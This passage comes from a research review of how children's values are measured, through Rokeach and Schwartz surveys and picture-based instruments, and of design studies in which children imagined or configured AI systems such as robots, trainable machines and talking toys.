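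McLellan had a vocabulary score for every boy but doesn't report testing whether boys with larger vocabularies ranked the values more consistently, so the question remains open. Boys who were inconsistent on one list tended to be inconsistent on the other (r = .48), which fits his suspicion, since one would expect this if some of them read with difficulty or took less care. If reading was the problem, an ordinary class would probably do worse than these boys, whose average IQ was above 112 in every grade. The school also required written permission from parents, and the boys who took part in grades 7 and 9 had markedly higher school test scores than those who didn't.

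McLellan also pointed out that ranking produces a value system for each respondent "whether or not one actually exists". A 12-year-old who has never thought about inner harmony still has to rank it, and the completed form doesn't show which positions were guesses. He thought the ranking format was adequate but recommended developing different words for school-age respondents.

Still, the boys had priorities that were to some extent their own, even if the survey measured them roughly. Each boy's ranking correlated at about .7 with his own ranking three weeks later, so the boys were not ranking at random. They were also not all reproducing the same approved order, since the average correlation between boys in the same grade was between .04 and .36, depending on which groups McLellan compared.

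Some values ranked very differently across grades. "Independent" was 15th in grade 7, 11th in grade 9 and 4th in grade 11. "Clean" was 2nd in grade 7 and 16th in grade 11. "Logical" was last in grade 9 but 9th in grade 11. Each grade was a different group of boys, so some of these differences may reflect who took part rather than age.

The shift in "logical" is especially hard to interpret. Older boys may care more about logic, or they may just know the word better. Respondents pick out the most important values first, so they are likely to rank words they don't understand last. A low rank could mean that pupils reject a value or that they don't clearly understand it.

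### Freedom, obedience and moral reasoning

Although McLellan doubted the vocabulary, he found that some of the ranks were related to how the boys reasoned. He scored the interviews using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal ethical principles. None of the boys reached the sixth stage.

McLellan predicted at which stages of moral reasoning 14 of the values would rank highest. "Freedom" would rank highest among boys who reasoned from self-interest and those who reasoned from rights that people have agreed on. "Obedient" would rank highest among boys who wanted to avoid punishment and those who respected law and authority. Both predictions were correct for the sample as a whole. "Obedient" ranked sixth of the 18 instrumental values at the law-and-authority stage and last at the agreed-rights stage.

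To combine the two values in one score, McLellan subtracted each boy's rank for "freedom" from his rank for "obedient". A high score means that the boy ranked "freedom" high and "obedient" low.

| Stage | Basis of moral reasoning | Boys | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | avoiding punishment | 8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | self-interest and fair exchange | 30 | 8.5 |
| 3 | the approval of others | 20 | 5.2 |
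| 4 | duty, law and authority | 14 | 2.4 |
| 5 | agreed rights and rules | 6 | 8.8 |

In an analysis of stages 2 to 4, the scores differed significantly between stages but not between grades. This is decent evidence that adolescents' rankings can reflect a real difference in outlook. The score would be a poor way to assess one boy, though, because scores within a stage typically varied by about six places either side of the average. A high score also doesn't show that a boy would choose freedom over obedience, because the two values are on separate lists.

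The averages for stages 2 and 5 are almost the same, although the reasoning is quite different. A boy who wants to do as he likes and a boy who thinks rules need people's consent both rank freedom high and obedience low. They would probably disagree about whether an AI system should help someone break a rule that everyone had agreed to, but a developer couldn't tell this from their scores.

McLellan's other predictions had mixed success. He was right about 8 of the 14 values in grade 7, 11 in grade 9 and only 5 in grade 11. Guessing would have given him three or four. The oldest boys gave the steadiest rankings, so unsteady answers can't easily explain why his predictions failed for them. The values that Rokeach had classed as moral separated the stages no better than the other instrumental values did.

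### Larger surveys in schools

Beech and Schoeppe, of New York University, published a study in 1974 of 739 New York pupils in grades 5 to 11, the youngest of whom would have been about ten. McLellan had earlier compared his Michigan results with their unpublished data on 564 New York pupils in grades 7, 9 and 11. Judged by eye, the values seemed to rise and fall with age in broadly similar ways. "Salvation" was an exception, since it stayed around 17th place in New York but ranked above tenth in Michigan until grade 11, when it dropped to 17th there too. The general agreement makes it less likely that the age differences in Michigan were an accident of one small, all-white school.

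For *Differences of religion and sex in the value systems of Northern Ireland*, McKernan and Russell (1980) surveyed 751 fifteen-year-olds at 12 schools, some in areas of severe political violence. They used Form E, in which pupils write the numbers 1 to 18 beside the printed values instead of moving labels. Most pupils finished in 20 to 25 minutes, and only three spoiled their forms. Fifteen-year-olds can therefore complete the task, though they may not have understood every item.

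"A world at peace" came first among the terminal values, followed by "freedom" and "happiness". Among the instrumental values, "honest", "clean" and "loving" ranked highest, "obedient" was tenth, and "intellectual", "imaginative" and "logical" came last. Fifteen-year-olds in Michigan had also put "logical" last, which again might be because the word is difficult. But difficult vocabulary can't fully explain the rankings, because "ambitious" and "responsible" are no easier and came fourth and sixth.

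The pupils ranked "national security" last of all the terminal values. This seems odd, since they lived with political violence and ranked peace first, and Rokeach explained the phrase as "protection from attack". Perhaps the word "national" put them off in a place where people disagreed about which nation they belonged to. McKernan and Russell raise a similar doubt about "freedom" and "equality", which the two communities may have understood differently. Catholics ranked equality sixth and Protestants ranked it eleventh. McKernan and Russell also warn that pupils may have serious trouble understanding values that the questionnaire doesn't connect to any particular issue. The retest figures they quote for Form E, .74 and .70, come from an earlier study by Feather, and they didn't retest their own pupils.

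*Values of Early Adolescents Compared by Type of School* (1986) reports how 266 children aged 10 to 12 from five schools ranked values on a modified version of a Form D, apparently Rokeach's. White children from better-off families outside the cities ranked achievement and recognition high. The poorer, ethnically mixed urban group ranked personal satisfactions above achievement, reputation, religious faith and a secure country. Children in Catholic groups ranked faith and personal virtues high and prosperity fairly low. These plausible differences suggest that ten-year-olds can give meaningful answers to a simplified list. However, with only five schools, the researchers could hardly separate the effects of income, ethnicity and location. A developer who tested a product in one school might mistake that school's priorities for those of children in general.

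Jenkins (1975), in *Value Differences in Adolescent Drug Abusers and Non-Drug Users*, gave Rokeach's survey to 1,873 pupils in grades 7 and 9 in Tempe, Arizona. He compared pupils who said they had used drugs, including alcohol, at least six times with non-users. Among both boys and girls in grade 9, the two groups ranked the values differently. "Mature love" and "an exciting life" distinguished the drug users most clearly. So at 14 or 15, pupils' rankings have some connection with what they say they do.

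Jenkins went further and concluded from the rankings of instrumental values that the drug users were narrow-minded, fearful and unimaginative. Rankings can't support this, because a pupil who puts "courageous" 15th may be brave but think that 14 other good qualities matter more.

### What an average shows about one child

The groups in Northern Ireland had very similar average priorities. The correlation between Protestants' and Catholics' average rankings was .94 for the terminal values and .95 for the instrumental ones. For boys and girls, the correlations were .96 and .91. Because these figures compare group averages, they don't show that nearly all the pupils wanted the same things.

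But averages can agree closely even when individuals don't. If the rankings of two pupils picked at random correlate at r, the average rankings of two groups of n pupils from the same population will correlate at about nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With 375 pupils in each group, roughly the numbers in Northern Ireland, an r of only .04, which means almost no agreement between individual pupils, is enough to give a correlation of .94 between the group averages.

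Stable group averages therefore show that pupils' answers contain some shared information, and that the survey can detect differences between large groups. They don't show that a typical child agrees with the average or would give the same answer next month. In Northern Ireland, "Honest" ranked highest among the instrumental values with a median of 3.8, so about half the pupils put it fourth or lower. The average is even less informative for a value in the middle of the list. Pupils may all find it moderately important, disagree sharply about it, or have placed it at random because they didn't understand it.

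A company might reasonably use pupils' average ranking from such a survey to decide which qualities to discuss with teachers or test in a product for schools. But if it used the same average to configure an assistant for one pupil, it would often be wrong about that pupil.

### From abstract words to pictures

Later researchers tried to make the questions easier by replacing abstract words with something more familiar. The wording of the Schwartz Value Survey was too complex for children. In 2001, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues published results with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. One sample was girls aged 13 and 14 in Uganda. Five of Schwartz's ten values were distinct in the girls' answers, and the other five were mixed together.

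In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, Döring, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) consider portraits unsuitable for children under about ten, because answering them requires both reading skill and abstract thinking about personality. One portrait describes someone who wants equal treatment and equal opportunities for everyone in the world. A child has to read the description, work out what sort of person it is, and then compare that person with herself.

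An older and more pessimistic view was that young children have no values of this kind to measure. Inhelder and Piaget, whom McLellan quotes, thought that ideals such as social justice and freedom of conscience begin to matter at about 13 to 15, and that before then children can neither understand nor feel them, apart from occasional glimpses. If they were right, simpler wording wouldn't make the survey work for younger children.

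The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children, which Döring and colleagues introduced in 2010, made it possible to test this view. It has 20 cartoon-like pictures, two for each of Schwartz's ten values. In each picture a child does something that expresses a value, with a short caption. For example, a child in a helmet rides a bicycle "to be safe", and a winner stands on a podium "to be best". Twito, Israel and colleagues (2019), in *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, describe the procedure they used with seven-year-olds:

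1. The experimenter asks how the child would like to be in future, shows the pictures on removable stickers and reads every caption aloud.
2. The child chooses two pictures that are very important.
3. The child chooses two that are not at all important.
4. From the rest, the child chooses four that are important and four that are not important.
5. The remaining eight go into a middle category.
6. Each picture gets a score from 1 to 5 according to its category, and the researcher averages the two scores for each value.

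Sorting 20 pictures into categories is much less work than ranking 18 phrases, because the child never has to order the pictures within a category. The sort still shows which picture the child ranks higher in 148 of the 190 possible pairs, almost as many as the 153 pairs in one of Rokeach's lists. Like Rokeach's ranks, though, the scores depend on each other.

Pictures can also bring in details that the researcher didn't intend. When Döring and colleagues adapted the survey for Bulgaria, they had to redraw a church scene that stood for tradition because the original church was not Orthodox. A child who picks the cyclist may want to be safe in general or may just like bicycles.

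### What the picture studies found

Döring and colleagues gave the picture survey to 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. They mapped the answers from each country with multidimensional scaling, as Feather and Peay had done for Rokeach's values. In all six countries, the pictures fell into Schwartz's four broader groups, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness to change opposite conservation. For example, children who gave high scores to helping others tended to give low scores to winning and being in charge.

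The researchers started each map from the arrangement that the theory predicts and let the computer adjust it to fit the data. This helps to avoid poor solutions but might also favour the theory. Two checks reduce this concern. On the usual measure of misfit, the maps scored .15 to .23, compared with about .30 expected for random data. The fifth-graders also filled in the portrait questionnaire, and their answers to the two instruments agreed well in four countries and somewhat less well in Bulgaria and New Zealand.

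In five of the countries, self-transcendence was the most important group of values and self-enhancement the least. In New Zealand, openness to change was slightly ahead of self-transcendence, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the samples was representative, and the American one had only 63 children, all from private schools. The maps also describe groups of children, so Döring and colleagues claim only that conflicts between values show up across many children's choices, not that each child is aware of them.

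Results can change if researchers use the same pictures differently. Álvaro, Pascual Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Schwartz's human values scale in Spanish children*, interviewed 411 children aged 6 to 12 in Madrid. The interviewer showed each picture separately, explained the value and asked the child to rate its importance from one to five stars. The answers again fitted Schwartz's structure, but children under ten scored higher than older ones on self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. Since openness and conservation are supposed to conflict, a likely explanation is that the younger children simply gave more stars, which the sorting task would not have allowed.

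Twito and colleagues compared the picture choices of 205 seven-year-old twins in Israel with their behaviour in a computer game, in which the children collected gems to free a city from a wizard. Three times, a character offered each child some gems now or twice as many later. About 53% of the children waited all three times, and 14% never waited.

The researchers expected children who valued conservation to take the certain reward, and children who valued self-enhancement to wait for the larger one. Both links appeared but were weak, with correlations of −.15 and .13, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in waiting. The link with self-enhancement was no longer significant after controlling for the child's sex. The contrast was clearer at the extremes, where 23% of the children who most valued conservation never waited, compared with 3% of those who most valued success and power.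 The pictures seem to measure something related to children's behavior, but the links are too weak to predict what an individual seven-year-old will do.

### Children's values or the instrument?

Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues (2026), in *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence*, reviewed 45 studies of children aged 5 to 14, all of which used Schwartz's theory. Researchers found the four wider groups of values wherever they tested for them. Fewer than half of the studies that tested all ten narrower values found a perfect fit, although misplaced items were usually in a neighbouring position and never in the opposite one. This is good evidence that children have organised values before adolescence. None of the studies tested Rokeach's 36 words, so the review doesn't show that those words capture children's values.

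Five- and six-year-olds have difficulty with both the instrument and the values. Most can't read Rokeach's list, so a written version won't work. Abramson, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2018) gave Israeli children aged 5 to 12 the picture survey. The experimenter shows the pictures in two sets of ten, which makes the task easier for the youngest. According to the review, all ten values were distinct among the five-year-olds and the eight- to nine-year-olds, but not among the six- to seven-year-olds or the ten- to twelve-year-olds. Children presumably don't lose and regain an understanding of values, so the pattern probably reflects noise in the samples or the measurement.

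Young children's priorities are also less stable. In longitudinal studies, scores for a value correlated at only about .2 to .5 from one survey to the next among children aged about five to seven, compared with about .4 to .8 from age ten. Measurement error may explain some of the difference, but researchers can't yet say how much. They also know almost nothing about values before age five.

The main problem with surveying children between seven and nine is the instrument, because they cannot yet handle abstract descriptions of values. They tend to explain a value by describing a particular situation, such as sharing a toy, where older children talk about the general idea. An inconsistent ranking of "inner harmony" at this age is therefore weak evidence about the child. Children's picture choices are organised much like adults' answers, and one large study across many countries found that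 individual children's values fitted Schwartz's structure best at 9 or 10. So pictures or animated clips with spoken explanations are a better way to find out what an eight-year-old cares about, as long as the researcher checks what the child thinks is happening in them.

Children aged 10 to 12 are a borderline case. Many can manage portraits, and the fifth-graders in the six-country study gave fairly similar answers to portraits and pictures. The 1986 school study suggests that a modified list of words can detect differences between groups of children this age. But McLellan's retest figures start with boys of about 13, who found the ranking harder than older pupils did, so there is little basis for trusting how an individual child of 10 to 12 ranks the original list. Parents' answers can't easily replace the children's. In a Brazilian study of children aged 8 to 12, the children's values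 were more closely related to what they thought their mothers valued than to what the mothers reported.

From about 13, children have less trouble with the words, but changes in their values become a larger problem. Rokeach's survey can still be used to compare groups of teenagers if someone checks how they understand the harder items. In the review, self-transcendence came first in 28 of the 34 samples of children aged 12 and under. From 13, openness to change came first in five out of six. The rise of "independent" in Michigan fits this pattern, so it probably reflects a real change in what the boys wanted and not just better reading.

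Teenagers' values can also depend on the setting. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) asked adolescents in Israel and Germany about their values as family members, students, citizens and members of an ethnic group. In two minority groups in Germany, adolescents who rated self-direction or conformity as more important within their ethnic group tended to rate the same value as less important in the other settings. Such a teenager might want a homework assistant that encourages independence and a family assistant that respects custom. A single ranking of guiding principles in life would not show this difference.

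## Design sessions in which children imagined AI systems

In the questionnaire studies, children chose from values that adults had listed and answered about their own lives. In the design sessions at the University of Maryland, children invented machines, and researchers looked for values in what the children drew and said. This evidence is much more directly about AI, but the researchers chose the words for the values, so the results depend on how well those words fit the children's ideas.

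In a 2024 study, Dwivedi and colleagues had 10 children and 9 adults design machines together. Two researchers then coded the results. The children did not rank anything.

### How the session worked

The children belonged to a standing team of children and adults who design technology together at the university. Families hear about the team by word of mouth and join a waiting list. Five of the children were 8, four were 11 and one was 13. Most of the adults had a background in education or in how people use computers, and two had a background in machine learning.

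The study covers the team's third session on machine learning. In the first, the children used Google's Teachable Machine, a website where people without coding experience can train a program to sort images by giving it labelled examples. In the second, the older children and one 8-year-old trained an app to recognise objects in a museum exhibit. The third opened with a question about how the children would help a friend fix mistakes while learning something. The group also discussed everyday uses of machine learning, including a system that switches off a light when it detects someone hiding under the bedcovers.

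Each child then worked with an adult to design a machine that its user could train, for a problem the child had chosen. Each pair filled in a large storyboard with sections for the machine's inputs and outputs, its technology, its use in real life, its training, the mistakes it might make and how it would recover from them. Afterwards, they presented the machines to the whole group.

| Child | Machine |
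|---|---|
| Brian, 8 | smart glasses that solve any maths problem or crossword |
| Ed, 8 | a robot that folds clothes |
| Luke, 8 | a "Robocalculator" that comes when called and whispers maths answers |
| Nancy, 8 | a portable food store that cooks to order |
| Ollie, 8 | a light controller that works only for her |
| Adrian, 11 | a robot security guard that deals with bullies and his younger brother |
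| Alan, 11 | an emotion detector that calls his mother when he is sad |
| Denny, 11 | a light controller for doing homework |
| Penny, 11 | a bracelet that warns cheerleaders of a fall and inflates a mat |
| Kevin, 13 | a home-security system with a hologram of the house |

### How the children imagined machines

Most of the children wanted a tool that people control. Dwivedi and colleagues compared the designs with pairs of metaphors from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, such as "intelligent agents", which act with little oversight, and "supertools", which extend what a person can do. Seven designs were supertools, Adrian's was an intelligent agent, and Brian's and Alan's were a mixture. The children gave some of the machines names but mostly didn't treat them as people. Only Alan's and Adrian's machines could recognise emotions, and neither expressed any. When Alan was sad, he wanted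 his machine to call his mother so that she could comfort him.

All the children except Penny and Ollie assumed that their machine would understand speech, and many expected it to watch them through cameras all the time. Several had clear ideas about how it might fail. Kevin worried that the system would hear a friend mention an alarm and call the emergency services. Penny thought that her bracelet might react too late or inflate the mat too often. Five children would correct errors by giving the machine more examples, and Penny specified that these should differ from the earlier ones. Brian insisted that his glasses would never make a mistake, and underlined "never" on the storyboard.

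These observations are useful to anyone who designs AI for children, and none of them depends on Rokeach's list. However, the study ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The children gave their machines one-way commands instead of conversing with them, and children used to chatbots might well imagine something else.

### The values that the researchers found

The researchers coded ten storyboards, more than three and a half hours of video, more than an hour and a half of audio and three sets of field notes. They based their understanding of Rokeach's categories partly on an earlier study that had used them to classify energy-saving devices.

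| Value | Designs | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | the machine is efficient or competent, or makes its user so |
| Logic | 10 | how the child would set up and train the classifier |
| Helpfulness | 10 | the machine helps someone with a task |
| Responsibility | 10 | the child expects it to work reliably or recover from errors |
| Obedience | 6 | the machine is dutiful, or its user controls it |
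| Cleanliness | 2 | Ed's and Kevin's designs, no quotation |
| Self-control | 1 | Adrian's design, no quotation |
| Courage | 1 | Adrian's design, no quotation |
| Cheerfulness | 1 | Luke's design, no quotation |
| A comfortable life | 7 | for example, the right lighting for homework |
| Family security | 3 | calling a mother, protecting teammates, guarding a home |
| Inner harmony | 1 | Alan's machine detects sadness and anger and helps to relieve them |
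| An exciting life | 1 | Penny's bracelet is for cheerleading |

Dwivedi and colleagues write that the coders agreed on ten instrumental values, but name only nine. Four of the values appear in every design, so they can't show how the children differed from each other. These four account for 40 of the 51 instrumental labels in the table.

In a 2023 workshop paper, Dwivedi and colleagues report an earlier analysis of five storyboards by five children. They found the same four universal values and the same four terminal values. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both papers describe the same bracelet and emotion detector and use the same pseudonyms. But the larger analysis, with twice as many designs, added no terminal values.

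### The case for family and comfort

Dwivedi and colleagues use this coding to argue that debates on AI overlook family and comfort. They point out that discussions of safety and security in AI usually concern misuse, such as hacking or weapons. For the children, security also meant that someone looks after the people they care about.

Alan's machine is an example of why this might matter. A company could build an emotion detector that consoles a sad child itself, or one that puts the child in touch with a parent. Both could protect the child's data equally well and work equally well for children of every background, so a review limited to privacy and fairness wouldn't favour either, though one that included family might.

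Dwivedi and colleagues call family and comfort high priorities for the children, but the counts can't show this, because a value can appear in a design without being a priority. Family security appeared in only three of the ten designs. Comfort appeared in seven, but the children had to think of an everyday problem for a machine to solve, and many such problems involve some inconvenience. The quotations are better evidence. Alan said that he just calls his mother when he's sad, which is a clear statement of what he wants, whatever label one gives it.

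### Whether the labels fit the quotations

The evidence for "logic" is especially weak. Rokeach explained "logical" as "consistent, rational". Dwivedi and colleagues found it in how children talked about programming their classifiers, and their example is Penny's plan to train the bracelet with 200 or more recordings. The plan shows that Penny understood something about training data, but not that she values being logical or wants a machine to be. The storyboard also had a section for inputs and outputs, so every child who completed it would provide the same sort of evidence.

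"Logical" fared very differently in research with the questionnaire, where McLellan's ninth-graders ranked it last. These studies can't establish whether young people want logic in machines but care little about it in themselves. McLellan's pupils compared the word with 17 others, whereas the Maryland children, who were mostly younger and from a different generation, didn't have to choose between values. Perhaps most importantly, a Maryland child could receive the code "logical" without using the word or knowing what it meant.

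"Responsibility" has a similar problem. Rokeach's explanation, "dependable, reliable", fits a machine that works. But when Luke said that the Robocalculator was "always right and never wrong", he may have been expressing a belief about computers rather than a wish. Brian thought the glasses needed no training because a computer already knows the answers. Someone who believes machines are infallible may never have considered how important reliability is, or what they would give up for it. The storyboard sections on mistakes and recovery also gave children a reason to talk about reliability even if they weren't already thinking about it.

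The researchers used "capability" to cover both competent machines and machines that made their users more competent. These are different things to want, since a homework assistant that does all the sums is very capable but may leave the child less capable.

In other cases, the researchers stretched Rokeach's definitions. He defined "a comfortable life" as "a prosperous life", but their example of a light that comes on at homework time has little to do with prosperity. He defined "family security" as "taking care of loved ones", but one of their three examples is a bracelet that protects a cheerleading team. Teammates may be loved ones, but with a third of the evidence about a sports team, a developer should be careful about concluding that children want AI to protect their families.

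The same feature could also receive several labels. Penny's machine tells people to get off the mat so that the falling cheerleader can land on it. The 2023 paper gives this as an example of helpfulness. The 2024 paper gives a nearly identical description as an example of an exciting life, and counts the protection of teammates towards family security. A design can express more than one value, but a developer who read only the labels might infer three separate wishes, when Penny mainly wanted nobody to get hurt.

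Obedience seems to be the most relevant finding for AI, but the coding is hard to follow. Dwivedi and colleagues count user control as part of obedience, and they write elsewhere that all the machines except Penny's bracelet would also act on explicit commands. By that definition, nine designs should arguably have the label instead of six. User control also covers more than obedience, because it can include limiting who uses a machine. Ollie's light, for example, is supposed to be difficult for other people to use.

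The coding left out some values that the children mentioned. Adrian wanted the robot to find out whether people would like to be his friend, and Dwivedi and colleagues discuss mind-reading as a way to nurture friendships, but "true friendship" isn't among the four terminal values they report. Luke's calculator fits in a schoolbag and can whisper answers, which Dwivedi and colleagues discuss as cheating on maths quizzes. The coding scheme doesn't capture this because it records only the values a design appeals to, not those it goes against. "Honest" isn't among the named values either. The children may still have cared about honesty, since a child designing a machine that folds clothes has little reason to mention it.

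### Adrian's robot

The coding fits Adrian's robot least well, which he calls "Handy Helper" or "Security". It follows Adrian around unseen and reads the mind of anyone he meets. If someone bullies him, it appears and slaps them, and it can abuse them verbally, because "words hurt more than weapons". It keeps his younger brother in check, helps with homework and warns Adrian when he is about to do something silly, such as grabbing a pointy stick. Every night it reflects on its mistakes, and it can fix them by itself if Adrian doesn't help.

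The researchers coded this design as showing obedience, self-control and courage, in addition to the four universal values. These seven labels leave out that the robot hits people and reads strangers' minds, so someone who saw only the labels would picture a brave and disciplined assistant.

Rokeach explained "self-controlled" as "restrained, self-disciplined". The researchers don't give their reasons for using the term, but they may have had the nightly reflection in mind. However, a robot that slaps people isn't restrained in how it treats them. "Helpful" raises a similar question, since Rokeach explained it as working for the welfare of others, and the robot works for Adrian's welfare but against the bully's.

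The label "obedience" leaves out a conflict that Adrian noticed himself. He compared the robot to a dog that comes when its owner calls, but he also wanted it to have "a mind of its own" so that he wouldn't have to tell it what to learn. He then worried that a huge robot with rocket launchers might turn against him. His example helps explain why people might want both autonomy and control. Rokeach's "independent" would cover part of what he wanted, but the researchers don't name it among the values they found.

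Adrian's robot also counts against a prediction in the study. Dwivedi and colleagues noticed that designs with strong human control tended to be labeled "responsibility" and "obedience". They expect an autonomous robot to fail if it doesn't show obedience, because people wouldn't feel in control. Adrian's robot was the most autonomous of the ten designs and still had both labels, so the labels don't distinguish machines under human control from autonomous ones. The prediction may still be correct, but testing it would require people to use such a robot.

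Suppose a developer is deciding what a real assistant should do when a child asks for help against a bully. The assistant could comfort the child, suggest what to say, tell a teacher or insult the bully. "Helpful", "courageous" and "obedient" are all compatible with insulting the bully, and they make the insult sound like a virtue. From Adrian's own words, the developer can at least see that there is a decision to make and who might suffer from it.

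### Adults, voice assistants and stories as influences

Even with a perfect coding scheme, it would be unclear whose ideas the study was classifying, because Dwivedi and colleagues wanted the children and adults to be equal design partners who developed ideas together. This is a reasonable way to design something, but if both partners contribute, the values in the result belong to both of them, and the study attributes those values to the child.

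In some of the quotations, the children were responding to an adult's question or suggestion. Adrian had described only the slap when an adult asked whether the robot would respond physically or in some other way, and he mentioned the emotional damage in his answer. An adult then asked whether the robot read only a bully's mind or other people's too, and Adrian replied that it could read anyone's. Kevin's remark about cameras throughout the house also followed an adult's question about cameras. Dwivedi and colleagues cite that remark as an example of constant monitoring. To illustrate "a comfortable life", they quote a conversation in which an adult says that Denny's light controller could help anyone create their homework environment, and Denny nods.

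The children sometimes disagreed with the adults. When an adult suggested that Penny would just keep training the bracelet, Penny said no and proposed different examples. Alan, asked whether the machine might confuse sad with happy, thought it was more likely to mix up happy and fun. So the adults' questions probably influenced which topics came up more than they influenced the children's opinions. That influence still matters for a coding scheme that records whether a value is present, because its results depend on which topics come up.

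The opening activities may also have influenced the children's designs. The children had just discussed helping a friend and fixing mistakes, and the researchers later found helpfulness and reliability in every design. They had also seen a system that turned off a light when someone hid in bed, and two of the ten children designed light controllers, one of them for use in bed. These similarities may be coincidental.

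Children also borrow ideas from technology and fiction they already know. Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that Siri and Alexa inspired the children's voice commands. If so, "obedience" may partly reflect how voice assistants work. Adrian took the idea of a mind of its own from Rainbow Friends, a game on the platform Roblox. Adults borrow ideas too, and the resulting wishes are still real. But if children ask for obedient machines because existing machines are obedient, their requests tell a developer little about what they would choose if they knew of alternatives.

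### Ten children and two coders

Ten children are too few to estimate how common a value is. If they had been a random sample, six designs out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 26% to 88% of children. They were also not a random sample, since they had volunteered for a university design team and had already trained machines.

The small sample also makes it hard to study age. Dwivedi and colleagues found obedience in all the younger children's designs. If "younger" means the five 8-year-olds, only one of the five older children's designs, Adrian's, had it. A split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time if age made no difference, and with several values to compare, one such split could easily be due to chance. The difference may also come from attendance, since four of the 8-year-olds had missed the museum session, or from the coding, since Denny's and Kevin's machines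 took commands but apparently didn't count as obedient.

The two researchers don't report how often their labels agreed before they discussed them. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder had found obedience in six of the ten designs and they had agreed on eight, p₀ would be .80, pₑ would be .6 × .6 + .4 × .4 = .52, and κ would be .58, which most researchers would call moderate.

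Kappa might not have helped for the four universal values. If both coders found logic in all ten designs from the start, p₀ and pₑ are both 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researchers would have needed some designs without logic to show that they could recognise it. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the label was right, since two people can misread a design in the same way.

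Dwivedi and colleagues call their study exploratory, subjective and not conclusive. They say the sample was too small to examine the effects of child development, that a classroom usually can't provide one adult per child, and that they chose materials for sighted children. They don't discuss whether Rokeach's words suit machines, or how the storyboard might have affected the values they found.

A single session may also produce shallow answers. *Growing With the Condition* (2026), a paper on designing medical technology with children, notes that short sessions often reveal only immediate preferences. More sessions, or sessions limited to one age group, bring out deeper differences. The Maryland children had met before, but they designed their own AI systems only once.

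### Adults' values in design sessions

In an earlier Maryland project, *Designing for children's values* (2020), Elsayed-Ali, Bonsignore and colleagues used Rokeach's survey to guide children as they designed new technologies, according to Dwivedi and colleagues. Dwivedi and colleagues also cite the project for the claim that family and comfort are among children's highest priorities. Three of the project's four authors also worked on the later studies, so its agreement with those studies isn't independent.

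Starting with the values lets children discuss what a word means before anyone applies it to their ideas, but the list may also influence what they design. A child who has just heard about family security may design a machine that protects families only because the list suggested it. A study could combine the two approaches by letting children design first and then pick labels for their own machines. Comparing their labels with the researchers' would directly test the coding.

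Adults influence such projects even before a session begins. In *Applying the CHECk tool to Participatory Design Sessions with Children*, Van Mechelen, Zaman and colleagues (2014) worked with 49 children aged 9 and 10 in two Belgian schools on technology to prevent bullying. They used a checklist on which researchers write down both the official and the honest reason for each decision. Officially, they chose the age group because children start to use social media then, but the honest reason was that one of them needed another case for a doctorate. They had also decided on physical, digital objects before meeting the children, partly because these offered more scope for innovation than an app.

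In one discussion, the researchers asked the children what to do with any money their inventions might earn. A boy wanted a PlayStation for the class, while a girl wanted to help children in other schools. Some children changed their opinions as they talked with their classmates and the researchers. When the researchers finally proposed spending the money on more research, everyone shouted "Yes!" Van Mechelen and colleagues regard the consensus as a success, but they also ask how to control the researchers' influence on it. Someone who coded only the end of the conversation would conclude that the children valued research and would miss that one of them had wanted a PlayStation.

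The framing of the problem may also have affected what children designed in the two projects. In the Belgian schools, the researchers told a story about a teacher whose class didn't get along and asked for something that would improve team spirit. Adrian chose the topic of bullying himself and designed a robot that hits back. The two tasks differed too much for a proper comparison, but a child could plausibly have given either answer, depending on how an adult introduced the subject.

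Researchers have tried to make adults and children more equal partners in design sessions. In *Examining Adult-Child Interactions in Participatory Design*, Yip, Sobel and colleagues (2017) studied a team of adults and children aged 7 to 11 for a year. They found that partnerships could be balanced in some respects and unbalanced in others, for example in who leads the activity and in how people build on each other's ideas. *Creating a Mixed-Reality Installation with Families through Theatrical Co-Design* (2026) reports that adults often dominate when the group develops and judges ideas, even if everyone contributed equally at first. The researchers in that project built a joke "imagination scanner" that always gave children higher scores than adults. Some adults said afterwards that it had reminded them not to hold the children back.

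Adults can still help children with a storyboard. Without an adult's questions, Kevin might never have explained how the alarm could go wrong. But a researcher who wants to know what a child values could have the child write or say it before the adult joins in, and then record which ideas came from whom.

### Children who tested their own instructions

In more recent studies, children have written instructions for working AI systems. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five American primary schools created talking versions of their toys. The children described each toy's job, personality and limits on a worksheet. They then entered these descriptions in an app, which passed them to a language model as instructions, and chatted with the result.

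Xiao and colleagues coded toy designs by 71 children, drawing the categories from the children's own words instead of a fixed inventory. About 68% gave the toy a warm or happy personality, using words such as "kind" and "friendly", and 41% made it playful or funny. 58% wanted it to be civil, for instance by not using bad words or bullying anyone, and 38% said it should not hurt people. The children rarely mentioned intelligence, knowledge or efficiency.

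This is almost the reverse of the Maryland result, although the ages overlap. The Maryland researchers found capability and logic in every design and did not report "loving" or "polite" in any. The tasks most likely explain the difference. The Maryland children had to solve a problem with a trainable machine and explain how it worked, while the other group started with a favourite toy, most often a stuffed animal, and described its character. The same child might want a logical calculator and a kind teddy bear, so neither study gives a general list of what children value in AI.

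The toy study also points to a gap in Rokeach's inventory, which has no item that directly corresponds to not hurting people. "Helpful", "loving" and "a world at peace" come close, but a helpful system can do harm, as Adrian's robot shows. The children expressed many of their wishes as prohibitions, which are easier to turn into instructions and tests than a word like "loving". If a child says that a toy must not bully anyone, a developer can at least test this by trying to make the toy bully someone.

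Adults shaped these results too. The worksheets came with word banks, which may partly explain the popularity of words like "kind", and one would expect a rule against bad words in a classroom. Testing the toys corrected for this less than one might hope, because when a toy did something unexpected, most children corrected it in the chat or tried again, and few went back to change its settings. The settings may therefore show what a child first thought of writing more than what the child wanted after trying the toy.

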